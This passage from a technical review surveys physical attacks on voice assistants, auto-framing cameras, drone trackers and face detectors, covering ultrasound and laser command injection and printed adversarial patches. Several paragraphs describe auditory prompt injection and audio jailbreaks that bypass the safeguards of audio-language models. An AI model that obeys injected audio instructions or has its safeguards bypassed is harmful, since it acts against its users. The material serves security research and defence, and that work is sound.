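Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound to wake every tested device that had a wake word, and they got whole commands transcribed correctly on every device except the iPhone 6 Plus. The maximum distances ranged from 2 cm for waking the iPhone 6 Plus to 175 cm for commands to an iPhone 4s, and the Echo responded at up to 165 cm. The ultrasound was intense, at 125 dB measured 10 cm from the source. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a similar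 attack worked on an Android phone every time at 3 metres and on an Echo 80% of the time at 2 metres.

### Light

Attacks that use light can work from much farther away than those that use sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that a laser whose brightness follows a sound wave makes many small microphones produce the electrical signal for that sound. The light creates a current in the microphone's chip, and the circuits process that current like a signal from the diaphragm. When the team covered the chip with opaque material, light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably by making the diaphragm vibrate, so covering the chip would be only a partial defense.

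A Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus accepted commands sent by a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States, from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were harder to attack. At 60 milliwatts, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Samsung Galaxy S9. These figures are conservative because the team counted a distance only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row, but the targets were stationary and the corridor was quiet.

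The attack also works through closed windows, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone opening. Every device had several microphones, but shining light into one opening was enough. By comparing the microphones' signals, a device could have detected that only one was picking up a voice.

### A misheard word or an obeyed instruction

When attackers use ultrasound or light to inject commands, the recogniser transcribes the words correctly, so training it to resist perturbations wouldn't help. The device fails by accepting a command from someone who shouldn't be giving it. Songs with hidden commands, however, exploit a recognition error, since people hear music where the recogniser transcribes an instruction.

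An attacker doesn't need to hide a command if nobody is home. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) describes how an attacker can control a smart speaker by making it play commands to itself. The natural protection is to check who is speaking or ask for confirmation. The smart speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested accepted any voice by default, although Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by unrecognised voices.

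Assistants built on large audio-language models, which process sound and text together, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A conventional voice assistant mostly matches speech to a set of commands, but these models can follow instructions in any audio they process, including a recording that the user only wanted summarised. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies attackers who can alter this audio but can't control the user's request. The attack combines prompt injection with an adversarial perturbation, which changes how the model interprets the sound so that it follows the attacker's instructions.

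### Do the older attacks still work?

Perturbations computed for one recogniser may stop working when the manufacturer updates it. Chen and colleagues found seven clips that worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but no longer worked from July. An update could have broken them by accident. The team had also told the devices' vendors about the attacks and was waiting for their replies when it published. The *Devil's Whisper* clips from 2019 would probably fail on today's assistants, but we could infer little from that about whether an attacker could make new ones.

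Recent models are also vulnerable to sound played in a room. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), audio designed to bypass the safeguards of eight audio-language models often worked from 3 metres away, though the team did not try to hide it in this test. On one model, it worked much better when the team included room echoes in the optimisation. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) reports similar success against GPT-4o and Gemini with audio played from a phone to a laptop 1.5 metres away. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports that perturbing harmless recordings made five models produce forbidden answers. Bypassing a model's safeguards is different from making a speaker carry out an action, such as unlocking a door.

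The ultrasound effect has lasted longer because it depends on hardware. Zhang and colleagues' commands failed on the iPhone 6 Plus but worked on the later iPhone 7 Plus at 18 cm. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi Note 12 and a stand-alone microphone. It used frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, and corrected the signal for distortion in advance. The recogniser transcribed speech sent this way with a word error rate of 2 to 4% in background noise of 50 and 60 dB. The attack's success barely changed between 1 and 4 metres.

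In a listening test, 32 people couldn't tell the difference between background sound with and without the hidden signal. But they were all aged 21 to 63, and high-frequency hearing declines with age. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear them, so a child in the room might notice this newer attack.

Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and a major microphone manufacturer before they published their findings on light-based attacks in November 2019. A software update could make a speaker compare the signals from its microphones or require a PIN, but it can't make the existing microphones insensitive to light.

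### Headsets and conference microphones

Hiding commands in music is a poor way to attack headsets. A boom microphone might be 5 cm from the wearer's mouth and 1 metre from the attacker's loudspeaker. Sound pressure in open space is inversely proportional to distance from the source, so the attacker's sound must start with 20 times the pressure of the wearer's voice (26 dB more) to match it at the microphone. The attack is also useful only if the headset passes its audio to a voice assistant or a transcriber.

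Ultrasound is a greater concern because it exploits the microphone rather than a particular recogniser. Zhang and colleagues removed a microphone from a headphone and found that it also turned ultrasound into an audible-frequency tone, though a weaker one than the type of microphone used in phones produced. An attacker might therefore be able to add words to a call that the other participants hear but nobody in the wearer's room does. The headset's speech denoiser would probably let clear speech through, unless it was designed to keep only the wearer's voice. This is an inference, because the experiment tested a bare microphone without a denoiser.

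It would be hard to keep light on a headset's microphone while the wearer moves. A conference microphone on a table near a window is a better target, but it may average the signals from several microphones to pick up the person speaking. With eight microphones and light on only one, simple averaging would cut the amplitude of the injected sound to an eighth, a reduction of 18 dB. This might not be enough protection, since the smart speakers also had several microphones and still accepted the commands.

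Online meetings pose a different risk, because a remote participant's audio can reach an AI note-taker without passing through a room. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* names ChatGPT's Record Mode and Zoom's AI Companion as examples of assistants used in such meetings. An adversarial perturbation would still have to survive the call's audio compression and noise removal, but one that fails when played through a loudspeaker could work here. Research that tests attacks on audio files is therefore more relevant to meeting software than to smart speakers.

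## How does an auto-framing camera choose its picture, and what misleads it?

Some conference cameras use microphones to find the person speaking, so a sound played in the room can shift the framing as well as appear in the transcript. A face shown on a screen can also mislead a camera. There is less evidence about optimised perturbations, and the closest test was on drones that follow people.

### From people to a picture

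Makers describe the parts of auto-framing but rarely the exact rules. The usual procedure seems to be:

1. Detect the people in a wide picture of the room.
2. Track each person from one frame to the next.
3. Choose whom to include.
4. Compute a rectangle, called the crop, that shows those people at a suitable size.
5. Move gradually from the current crop to the new one.

Ford (2021), in *What's new in camera capture*, a talk for Apple's developers, explained that Center Stage on the iPad Pro follows the user within the full 12-megapixel picture from the ultra-wide front camera. It tracks bodies as well as faces, so it can follow someone who turns away from the camera. It also corrects the wide lens's distortion, and apps can't set the zoom while it is on.

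On the iPhone 17, Center Stage widens the picture when a second person joins the user in a call. Apple says the framing adjusts "to keep all people centered", so anything the detector mistakes for a person could change the picture.

Conference cameras offer more framing options. In one mode that HP describes for its Poly cameras, each person gets a separate close-up, but the camera switches to a single group picture when there are more than six people. With six people in the room, a poster of a face could presumably count as a seventh and end the close-ups. Another mode follows one presenter around the room. Lenovo's ThinkSmart Cam can count a nearby whiteboard as a person to keep it in the picture, according to the manual page *Smart features*.

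### How a wrong box becomes a wrong crop

A detector reports each face as a box, and the height of the box can set the zoom. If the face should fill a share $q$ of the picture's height and the box is $h$ pixels high, the crop's height is

$$C = \frac{h}{q}$$

Suppose the face should fill a quarter of the picture's height. (Ford gives no figure, and Lenovo's manual specifies only "a suitable size".) A face 200 pixels high then gives a crop 800 pixels high. If a perturbation makes the detector report a face height of 100 pixels, the crop shrinks to 400 pixels. The face is still 200 pixels high, so it now fills half the picture's height.

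An error in position does more damage when the crop is also too small. In widescreen format, the 800-pixel-high crop is about 1,422 pixels wide. If the detector places the face 300 pixels too far to the right, the real face appears left of centre but stays well inside the picture. The 400-pixel-high crop is only about 711 pixels wide, so the same error puts the centre of the face about 56 pixels from the left edge. A face 150 pixels wide would be partly cut off.

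A limit on zoom would reduce the damage. Ford says Center Stage avoids enlarging the image beyond its real resolution, which is why its output can't exceed 1920 by 1440 pixels. If a camera followed this principle strictly and sent a picture 720 pixels high, its crop would be at least 720 pixels high. The 200-pixel face in the example would then fill at most 28% of the picture's height, however small the detector's box was.

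That limit doesn't help when the detector mistakes something else for a person. Suppose the user is on the left of the wide picture and a poster of a face hangs 2,000 pixels to the right. A widescreen crop that includes both faces must be at least 2,150 pixels wide and about 1,209 high. Even though the detector has measured the user's own face correctly, the user shrinks to a sixth of the crop's height and ends up at its left edge, with the wall in the middle.

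Gradual movement hides brief errors. Many programs smooth a changing value by moving a fixed fraction $a$ of the way to the new target in each frame:

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + a\,(C^{*} - C_{t-1})$$

With $a = 0.05$, a single bad frame that sets a target of 400 pixels instead of 800 shrinks the crop only to 780 pixels. After one second of bad frames, at 30 frames per second, the crop is down to 486 pixels. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that keeps working while the person moves, which is harder than fooling the detector in one photograph, but a printed pattern that manages this can affect the crop throughout the call.

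### Finding the speaker by sound

Logitech's Rally Bar, a camera and loudspeaker system for meeting rooms, has a mode called Speaker View that shows whoever is talking. According to Logitech, a small viewfinder camera detects everyone in the room, and the built-in microphones detect which direction the voice is coming from. The main camera then shows that person.

A camera with two or more microphones can calculate the direction of a voice from small differences in when the sound reaches each one. If two microphones are 10 cm apart and the person speaking is 30 degrees to one side, the sound travels 5 cm farther to one microphone and arrives about 0.15 milliseconds later. Echoes interfere with the calculation because they arrive from other directions. Logitech lists strong reverberation and glass panels among the conditions that can affect how closely the camera zooms in.

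The camera changes its picture slowly, to avoid jumping around. Logitech gives these times for the beta version:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts speaking | That person | Typically 5 to 8 seconds |
| A second person starts speaking | Both people | Up to about 10 seconds |
| The second person continues without interruption | Only the second person | Up to 15 seconds |
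| Nobody speaks | Everyone in the room | Up to 60 seconds |
| A remote participant starts speaking | Everyone in the room | Up to 120 seconds |

Lenovo's camera starts to track a speaker when the voice exceeds 60 dB for more than two seconds. A cough or a slammed door is too short to trigger it, but a recorded voice played from a phone on the table probably could. Logitech combines sound with detection of people, so the phone might have to lie near someone, or near something the detector mistakes for a person. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the neural network in either case.

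The behavior in the last row also gives a remote caller a little control over the picture, because the caller can make the camera switch from one speaker to the whole room by talking for long enough. This is intended, but the wider view could show someone who thought they were out of the picture.

### When the camera's movement changes the next detection

In a webcam with a fixed lens, the detector can work on the whole wide picture while the program cuts the crop from a copy. The crop then has no effect on what the detector receives next. If the detector reports half the true height of a face, the crop becomes too tight and stays that way, but the error doesn't grow. Once the misleading pattern leaves the view, the crop can recover. (A designer could save computing power by running the detector only on the current crop, and this would remove the separation.)

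A motorised camera that detects people in its own picture differs from a digital crop because every turn or zoom changes the next picture. If the picture is 1,080 pixels high and the face should fill a quarter of it, the target height is 270 pixels. If the detector reports half the true height, the camera zooms in until the face is really 540 pixels high, the same result as with a digital crop. But zooming in also makes the attacker's pattern larger and sharper. If the detector then reports only a third of the true height, the camera keeps zooming until the face is 810 pixels high, three quarters of the picture.

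Movement can also end an attack by pushing the pattern out of view, or it can make an error in position much worse. For example, if the detector reports a person to the right of centre wherever the camera points, the camera could keep turning until it reaches its mechanical limit. A digital crop can move only as far as the edge of the wide picture.

A motorized camera doesn't always create a feedback loop between framing and detection. TechPowerUp (2022) reported that the Rally Bar's main camera pans and zooms as the speaker changes, while its wide-angle viewfinder keeps the whole room in view. If the software uses only the viewfinder to find people, moving the main camera can't affect what the software detects next.

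### Faces on screens, passers-by and reflections

*Consent in Context*, a poster by Golap, Islam and Hasan presented at the usable-security conference SOUPS in 2025, describes four ordinary situations in which auto-framing brings unintended people into the picture. The camera may include a digital face, a passer-by or a person reflected in a shiny surface, or it may include someone because it reacted to a sound. The poster mentions Apple's Center Stage and Samsung's Auto Framing as examples of the technology. It shows that these things can happen but doesn't report how often.

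Golap and colleagues call this spoofing, but they didn't compute any perturbations. The four situations also involve different kinds of error. When the camera frames a face on a screen, it mistakes an image for a person in the room. With a passer-by, the detector correctly finds a person, but the camera wrongly includes them in the picture. Training the detector to resist perturbations wouldn't prevent this second error, and according to the poster, the behaviour matches the feature's intended function.

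The team also surveyed 50 people, who tried auto-framing and saw how the picture changed. At the start, 32% said they were concerned about auto-framing. The share rose to 38% after the digital faces, 60% after the passers-by and 64% after the reflections, then fell to 58% after the sound cues. These figures can't show which situation worried people most, because each answer may also reflect the situations before it. Two thirds wanted the camera to ask permission before including anyone else, and only one of the 50 preferred automatic inclusion.

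Similar problems occur in real meeting rooms. Lars01, in *Cameras Camera [n] ExcludedArea*, a post on Cisco's user forum, describes a teaching room where a screen on the back wall showed the remote students. The Cisco camera tracked the screen as if the people on it were in the room. This is one user's report, but manufacturers clearly know about the problem. Poly (2023) recommends its Perimeter feature for rooms with "monitors on the walls that show pictures or videos of people". The installer enters the dimensions of the meeting area, and the camera ignores faces outside it when it chooses the picture.

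Other makers have similar settings. Logitech's *3.5 Camera Zone* describes an area where the camera looks for people to frame, and Cisco lets administrators mark areas to ignore, such as a glass wall. According to Webex's *Set up a video exclusion area on Room devices*, Cisco's excluded areas apply only to video tracking and framing, and administrators have to exclude sound separately.

A zone should keep a poster on the far wall from affecting the picture, but it can't exclude a misleading pattern worn by someone inside the zone. It could also fail to exclude the poster if the camera judges distance by the size of a face, because a face printed at twice life size looks as large from 6 metres away as a real face does from 3 metres. The makers don't specify in their descriptions how the cameras measure distance, so this weakness is only a possibility.

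### The umbrella that makes a drone fly closer

Among tested devices, the most similar to an auto-framing camera is a consumer drone that films its owner from a steady distance. In *FlyTrap* (2025, accepted at the security conference NDSS 2026), Xie, Fakih and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas to make such drones come too close.

The user selects a person, and the drone's tracker stores a picture of them as a template. In each new frame, the tracker looks for the closest match and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had walked away.

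Xie and colleagues calculate how close it will get. An object of size $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels high, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera. Let $s_h$ be the size of the person and $s_u$ the size of the umbrella in front of them, and let the pattern shrink the tracker's box to a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's height. The drone stops when the box is as high as the person was at the starting distance $d_0$:

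$$\frac{f s_u}{d}\, r = \frac{f s_h}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{s_u}{s_h}\, r\, d_0$$

If the umbrella is 0.6 times the person's height and the box covers half of the umbrella, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 3.6 metres.

The team optimised the patterns on videos with a virtual umbrella added at decreasing distances. This produced a nested pattern, so that the tracker locks onto a smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches. The objective rewarded a small box and high confidence, since a drone may ignore an uncertain match. The team used expectation over transformation (EOT) to allow for tilt, rotation, brightness and colour.

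In tests on video, these patterns scored 54% on a success measure averaged over many thresholds for box size and confidence. An umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person on it scored 36%. With a new person in a new place, the patterns' score fell to 34% and the umbrella's to 13%.

The team ran the physical white-box test on four trackers. For safety, somebody carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size. The nested patterns, tested on two of the trackers, brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances, while patterns made without the series of decreasing distances never brought it that close. The study also reports that every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres every time, but this is weaker evidence, because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres and some runs began inside that limit.

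Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' trackers. A net gun for catching drones has a range of 9 metres, and an attack that projects light into a drone's cameras has a range of 6 metres.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
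| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

A recording of the DJI Mini 4 Pro's control screen showed the tracking box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached for the expected reason. The team suspects that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's tracking checks.

Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones. The team had computed it for MixFormer, an open tracker, without the series of decreasing distances, and it happens to look like a standing person. The other patterned umbrellas failed, which suggests that an umbrella alone isn't enough. But a small human figure might attract a person tracker even without optimisation. The commercial result may therefore resemble a camera framing a face on a wall screen as much as it resembles a perturbation fitted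 to hidden weights. Flying the same drones at an umbrella with an ordinary drawing of a person would show how much the optimisation adds.

### Swapping and dropping people

A camera that follows one presenter has to keep track of who is who. Many trackers predict where each person will be in the next frame, then match the predictions to the people the detector finds there. The predictions usually assume steady movement.

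*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this assumption without altering the image. The attacker moves close to another person and then speeds up or slows down, so the attacker's real position no longer fits the prediction. The tracker can then give the attacker's identity number to the other person. In simulation, the attack succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker whose method the attacker knew. The same movements succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers.

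These movements require precise control, so the team also designed two simpler manoeuvres that a person can perform by walking. The simpler manoeuvres worked in up to 45% of real-world tests. In a meeting room, somebody who crossed the presenter's path in this way might make the camera follow the wrong person. Group framing would be less vulnerable, because it includes everyone regardless of their identity numbers.

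Newer trackers store a learned description of each person and update it with every frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses white-box perturbations to attack this memory in two ways. One fills the tracker's limited number of places with false people, so that it drops real ones. The other corrupts the stored descriptions until they no longer match the right people. Corrupted memory carries over into later frames. Older trackers can recover more easily because they match each frame afresh.

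At worst, the attacks lowered a standard tracking score by about 30 points and made identity switches more than ten times as frequent. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated two physical versions, based on earlier measurements of real cameras. In one, sound shakes the camera's stabilisation sensor and blurs the picture. In the other, electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes. Phones often have stabilised cameras, but the simulations don't show whether sound could disturb their framing.

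### What would carry over to a webcam

The drone and the webcam share the weakness in the framing rule, since both use the size of the detector's box to decide how close the view should be. A shirt pattern that shrank the box would make a webcam crop too tightly. But a fixed webcam's crop doesn't affect the detector's input, so the nested pattern would lose its main advantage. A zoom limit could also stop the crop from tightening much.

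In one respect, the drone's tracker is also easier to disrupt, because it follows a single template that the user chose at the start. An auto-framing camera has to notice people who come and go, so it probably runs its detector repeatedly, and each correct detection gives it a chance to recover. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on the detector must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to disrupt this kind of multi-person tracker. At 30 frames per second, that means at most one failure in two seconds. The next section examines how reliably a pattern can hide a person from a detector, which is a different goal from shrinking the box.

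None of the studies described here tested an optimised perturbation on the auto-framing of a webcam, phone or conference camera, so they provide no measurements of how far a product's crop would drift, how long the error would last or whether a pattern made for an open detector would transfer to a closed one. The drone study gives little reason to expect easy transfer, because even between open trackers, the patterns made without the series of decreasing distances averaged 13% on the video success measure and the nested patterns averaged 4%.

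Earlier attacks on trackers used television screens and projectors. Xie and colleagues consider these impractical against drones because the attacker would have to carry the screen or, for a projector, find a flat surface and dim light. An attacker in a meeting room may not need to bring a screen, since many meeting rooms already have a large one on the wall.

If that screen is in the camera's view, it also lets a remote caller reach the victim's framing camera, which the caller otherwise couldn't do. The forum report from the teaching room suggests that a caller's ordinary face can be enough to attract the camera. A caller could also send a computed pattern, adjust it and watch how the picture changes, although the pattern would have to work despite video compression, the screen's brightness and the camera's angle.

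## Can a person hide from the face detector in a consumer camera?

A person can hide from the face detector in some phones and laptops at about arm's length by wearing a conspicuous patch on each cheek. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, made such patches without knowing how the devices' detectors worked. But they give only example pictures for the products, and they measured success rates on research detectors. They didn't test auto-framing.

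### How a detector decides that there is a face

A face detector examines many overlapping regions of a picture and proposes a box wherever there might be a face. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) represents each of these candidates as $h_i = (b_i, c_i, \mathbf{p}_i)$, where $b_i$ is the position and size of the box, $c_i$ is a confidence between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ holds the probabilities of different kinds of object. A face detector looks for only one kind of object, so only the box and the confidence matter. It discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.6.

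One face usually produces several candidate boxes. Many detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the program deletes the less confident box.

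Duplicate boxes around a face make it harder to hide. Suppose three boxes have confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80. A patch that lowers the first two to 0.30 doesn't hide the face, because the third still passes the threshold. The patch has to push every candidate box below the threshold. If one badly placed box stays above it, the face is still detected, but an auto-framing camera might crop the picture wrongly.

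A printed patch covers only a small area, but it can change the pixels there by any amount, unlike the faint perturbations in earlier sections. The detector calculates its confidence from everything in and around the bounding box, so a strong pattern on the cheeks can outweigh the eyes, nose and mouth even when they are visible. An attacker who has the detector's weights can find such a pattern by gradient descent on the confidence, usually with expectation over transformation (EOT) to allow for changes in distance and lighting.

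Detection finds a face in the image, and recognition then determines whose face it is. A recogniser turns the detected face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of known people. Unlocking a phone by face requires both steps, but auto-framing normally needs only detection.

### The first attack on a popular detector

*Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a widely used open-source detector made of three networks. The first network, P-Net, scans the picture in 12-by-12-pixel windows. To find larger faces, the detector also scans a series of shrunken copies, each 0.709 times as wide and high as the one before. The other two networks check the candidates that P-Net passes on. With the team's settings, a candidate needs a confidence of at least 0.6 in P-Net and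 0.7 in each of the others.

MTCNN's small window protects it against small disturbances. When a face 20 cm high shrinks to 12 pixels high, a patch of 5 by 6 cm covers only about 3 by 4 pixels. Fine detail disappears at that size, so the attacker needs a coarse pattern.

The team attacked only P-Net, since a candidate that fails there never reaches the other networks. They minimised

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3} L_{\mathrm{clf},i} + \alpha L_{TV} + \beta L_{BLK}$$

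The first term measures the face confidence in the three copies of the picture that contribute most to the detection. The second favours smooth patterns by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The third is optional and penalises black areas, which would look odd on a surgical mask.

Researchers printed adversarial patches in black and white and filmed people wearing them on a mask or on bare cheeks, at close, middle and long range. The face detector MTCNN missed faces much more often when people wore the patches. But the researchers had the detector's weights, and the patches didn't work well on people who weren't in the training pictures. Someone hiding from a camera with an unknown detector would need patches that also work on other detectors.

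### Patches for detectors the attacker doesn't know

Ma and colleagues reasoned that different detectors rely on roughly the same parts of a face, so a patch that stops several public detectors from picking up those parts might also work on a closed one.

To find out which parts a detector relies on, they used a method called Grad-CAM. The inner layers of a network produce grids, called feature maps, that record where certain patterns occur in the picture. Grad-CAM gives each feature map $A^r$ a weight $\alpha_r$, which measures how strongly the face confidence depends on it, and adds them up:

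$$\mathrm{AHM} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_r \alpha_r A^r\Big)$$

The result is an attention map, with high values in the areas that raise the confidence. The team combined the maps of three public detectors, MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes, into one map $H_i$ for each photograph $i$. They then adjusted the patches to make this map as even as possible, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{PAHM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| \mathrm{Clip}\big(H_i - \mathrm{Avg}(H_i)\big) \big\|$$

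where $N$ is the number of photographs and Clip replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Take a map with only four cells, with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, and only the first cell exceeds it, by 0.6, so the loss is 0.6. If all four cells were 0.3, the loss would be zero. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes, as in the attack on MTCNN.

Grad-CAM and the optimiser both use gradients, although Ma and colleagues present their method as an alternative to gradient-based attacks. The method differs from those attacks in the quantity it tries to reduce. It's also unclear how much the attention maps contribute. At 60 cm, the team reports a 40% improvement from adding a second detector and a further 12% from adding a third, but an attack that only lowered the confidence of several detectors at once might benefit in the same way.

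The team made a separate pair of patches for each wearer. They took eight photographs of the person with a checkerboard square on each cheek, at distances of 30, 60 and 90 cm and with different angles and lighting. After about 15 minutes of computing, they printed the two black-and-white patches, 5 by 6 cm each, on an ordinary laser printer.

### What the patches did, by device, distance and angle

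Seventeen people took part in the study. The table shows the main results.

| Target | Distance | Result with the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Camera apps of four phones | Varied | Hid the face in the examples shown, no rate given |
| Camera app of a Windows 10 laptop | Varied | Hid the face in the examples shown, no rate given |
| Surveillance camera | Varied | Hid the face in the examples shown, no rate given |
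| Photographs, research detectors | 60 cm | Hid the face in 97.5% |
| Video, one detector | 30 cm | Detector found the face in 3 of 575 frames (0.5%) |
| Video, one detector | 60 cm | Detector found the face in 11 of 645 frames (1.7%) |
| Video, one detector | 90 cm | Detector found the face in 19 of 352 frames (5.4%) |

The phones were a Samsung S10 5G, an iPhone XR, a Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro and a Vivo X21, all released in 2018 or 2019. Ma and colleagues describe the effect on these devices as consistent but give no counts, so we can't compare the phones or tell how often the patches failed. In the pictures, the devices still found the face when the team tried ten kinds of random pattern, which rules out the explanation that anything stuck to the cheeks would hide a face.

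The video results are the most relevant to auto-framing, because an attack must succeed in at least 98% of frames to disrupt the kind of multi-person tracker described in the previous section. Without patches, the detector found the face in all 647 frames. The patches hid the face in 99.5% of frames at 30 cm and 98.3% at 60 cm, but only 94.6% at 90 cm. At 30 frames per second, a 94.6% success rate would still give the tracker one or two correct detections per second, if they were evenly spread. So the patches might keep a desk webcam from following someone, but would probably be less reliable against a conference camera several metres away.

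Ma and colleagues suggest that the pattern becomes less distinct with distance and that some detectors blur it further by shrinking the picture. For a similar reason, patches 3 or 4 cm wide were much less effective than those 5 cm wide.

The team describes the effect of angle but gives no numbers. Hiding was easier when the wearer's head was turned away than when it faced the camera, because detectors work best on frontal faces. Hiding is therefore likely to be harder during a video call, when people usually face the screen.

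The patches also generally lowered the face confidence of six newer detectors that hadn't been used to make them, though two of these, YOLO8Face and DBFace, partly resisted the patches in good light. The results in near-darkness are harder to interpret because the detectors were less confident there even without patches, and one couldn't find faces at all.

The patches failed against the iPhone's Face ID, which projects infrared dots onto the face and measures its shape in three dimensions. They defeated face unlocking on the other three phones, presumably by hiding the owner's face rather than by letting a stranger in. On the iPhone, they still hid the face from the camera app. A depth sensor doesn't protect features that work from the ordinary picture, and auto-framing may well be one of them.

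### How the camera's own processing changes a patch

Hiding the face may not be enough, because Apple's Center Stage also tracks bodies. Researchers have long made patches that hide a whole person, but many that work on one camera fail on another.

Before a detector receives a picture, the camera processes the sensor's raw readings by filling in missing colours, removing noise, correcting the white balance, and adjusting contrast. This leaves people recognisable but changes the exact colours and edges of a patch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scene with six cameras. The detector's confidence varied a lot between cameras when the person had a patch, but hardly at all otherwise.

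To make a patch that works on any camera, the team trained a network to imitate this processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. They then solved

$$\max_{P}\,\min_{\Theta}\; L\big(g(I, f(P;\Theta)),\, Y\big)$$

where $P$ is the patch, $f$ is the imitated processing with settings $\Theta$, $I$ is the scene, $g$ is the person detector, $Y$ is the correct answer and $L$ measures the detector's error. The program spends 20 steps improving the patch, then 20 steps looking for the camera settings that weaken it most, and keeps alternating.

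The table shows the percentage of photographs in which each patch hid the person, with 20 photographs per camera. AdvPatch is an older patch from 2019.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone 15 | Redmi K20 | Huawei P50 | Samsung S22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Wei and colleagues, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Wei and colleagues, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
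| Wei and colleagues, worst camera settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 96 |

Searching for the worst camera settings improved the results, but using random settings, as EOT would, brought no improvement on average. The camera also explains less of the older patch's failure than the comparison suggests, because the new patch already reached 70% without any camera model. Other differences between the methods must account for most of the gap.

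The attacker in this study knew the detector but not the camera. Wei and colleagues computed the patch for YOLOv5, an open detector, and tested it on the same detector. The patch was also large, at a fifth of the person's height, or about 35 cm for an adult. The experiment shows that a phone's image processing is unlikely to stop a well-designed patch, but not that the patch would work on the phone's own detector.

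Another patch, T-SEA, almost never hid the person in the photographs, because the detector often drew several boxes on one body. Wei and colleagues counted the attack as failed even when a box covered only half the person. For an attacker targeting auto-framing, such a box might be more useful than hiding the person completely, since the camera would frame the wrong part of the body.

As a defence, the team also retrained the detector on pictures with these patches. Their best patch then never hid the person in the photographs, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. But the team photographed only six patches, none computed for the retrained detector, so an attacker who made a new one might do better. Compressing the picture as a JPEG barely helped against the best patch and made two weaker ones more effective.

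### Hiding who you are without hiding your face

An attack on face recognition often needs the detector to keep working, because the system must detect the altered face before it can mistake it for someone else's. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) therefore describes a perturbation that raises the detector's confidence in the face while changing the identity the recogniser reports.

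In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had the simpler aim of keeping a face recognition camera from identifying an authorised user. In their attack, DiPA, the user holds a phone near their mouth with a computed pattern on its screen. The team didn't have the camera's model, so they computed the pattern using three open face recognition models. They made each model's embedding of the face with the phone as different as possible from its embedding of the face alone.

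On a commercial camera, one version of DiPA, shown on a phone screen, made the system report the wrong identity in 56% of trials, and another did so in 48%. Three earlier kinds of patch, shown on the same screen, did so in between 24% and 28% of trials. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern didn't prevent recognition.

Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. Trials with the same face aren't independent, so the study is weak evidence of how well DiPA would work on other people. It also doesn't establish which version is better. The more successful version includes a penalty for abrupt changes between pixels, which the team had expected to matter less on a screen than on paper.

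DiPA wouldn't stop an auto-framing camera from following a person, because the camera still found the face. Average detection confidence was about 62 with DiPA, compared with 44 to 56 for the earlier patches. The team intended this, since they treated detection and recognition as separate parts of the system. However, DiPA might disrupt a camera that follows one presenter by appearance, because its tracker may compare stored descriptions much as a recogniser does.

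### Light, lasers and screen pixels

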